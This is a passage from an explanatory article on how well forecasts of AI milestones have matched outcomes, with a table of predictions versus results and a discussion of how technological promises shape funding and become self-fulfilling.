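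Forecasts of particular achievements are easier to check. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. That November, the institute published the first results from a panel of more than 300 experts, who gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. OpenAI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, came ten months later.

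| Achievement | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school essay | AI researchers, 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | AI researchers, 2016 | About 2022 | Later than forecast |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | AI researchers, 2016 | About 2050 | 2025 |
| Solve half the problems in MATH, a test of competition mathematics | Paid forecasters, 2021 | 2025 | 2022 |
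| Win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | 2025 |
| Help solve a Millennium Prize problem | Expert panel, 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 2026 |

Five of the six milestones came sooner than forecast. The sample is biased, because people remember surprises and because four of the six concern mathematics, where AI has improved fastest. The one milestone that needed a robot came later than forecast, as did driverless cars.

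Short-term forecasts have been more accurate. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked more than 400 people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. The results, published in early 2026, showed that forecasts of AI test scores were fairly close, with some slightly too high. But the leading AI start-ups reached roughly $30 billion in annualised revenue, about twice what respondents had expected.

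One likely reason for the larger misses is that forecasters underestimated how fast spending would grow. Researchers can judge how hard a problem is with current methods, but that doesn't help them much in predicting how many chips a company will buy.

### Promises that attract money

Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts change what people do. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente described a typical sequence. Researchers promise that a technology will do something valuable, and a government or company gives them money and time to develop it. The promise then becomes a target the researchers have to meet. Rivals start similar projects because they fear falling behind, and their interest makes the original promise look more credible.

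A forecast can help bring about its own success, as when the chip industry adopted Moore's law as a plan. Similarly, the regular relationship between computing power and AI performance gave companies a reason to pay for larger models.

Gordon and Helmer considered whether honest forecasting is possible when a forecast can change the outcome. Let f(x) be the probability that an event happens if forecasters announce a probability of x. An announcement is consistent if f(x) = x, and they showed that at least one such value always exists. But there may be several. Suppose that announcing 10% scares off investors and leaves the real chance at 10%, while announcing 80% attracts enough money to raise it to 80%. Either forecast would be correct, so the forecaster's choice between them would affect how likely the event is.

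Money can't make an impossible technology work, and people who need funding have a reason to exaggerate. In his study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the engineers closest to the work knew its uncertainties well. The most confident people were slightly further away: they were committed to the technology but did not produce the data themselves. Investors and journalists often hear from this second group.

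Promises about a technology can also attract funding for different work. Drexler's vision helped make nanotechnology famous, which gave researchers in chemistry and materials science good reason to use the name for their own work. Most of the public money went to that work, so the funding looked like support for Drexler's forecast but did little to advance it.
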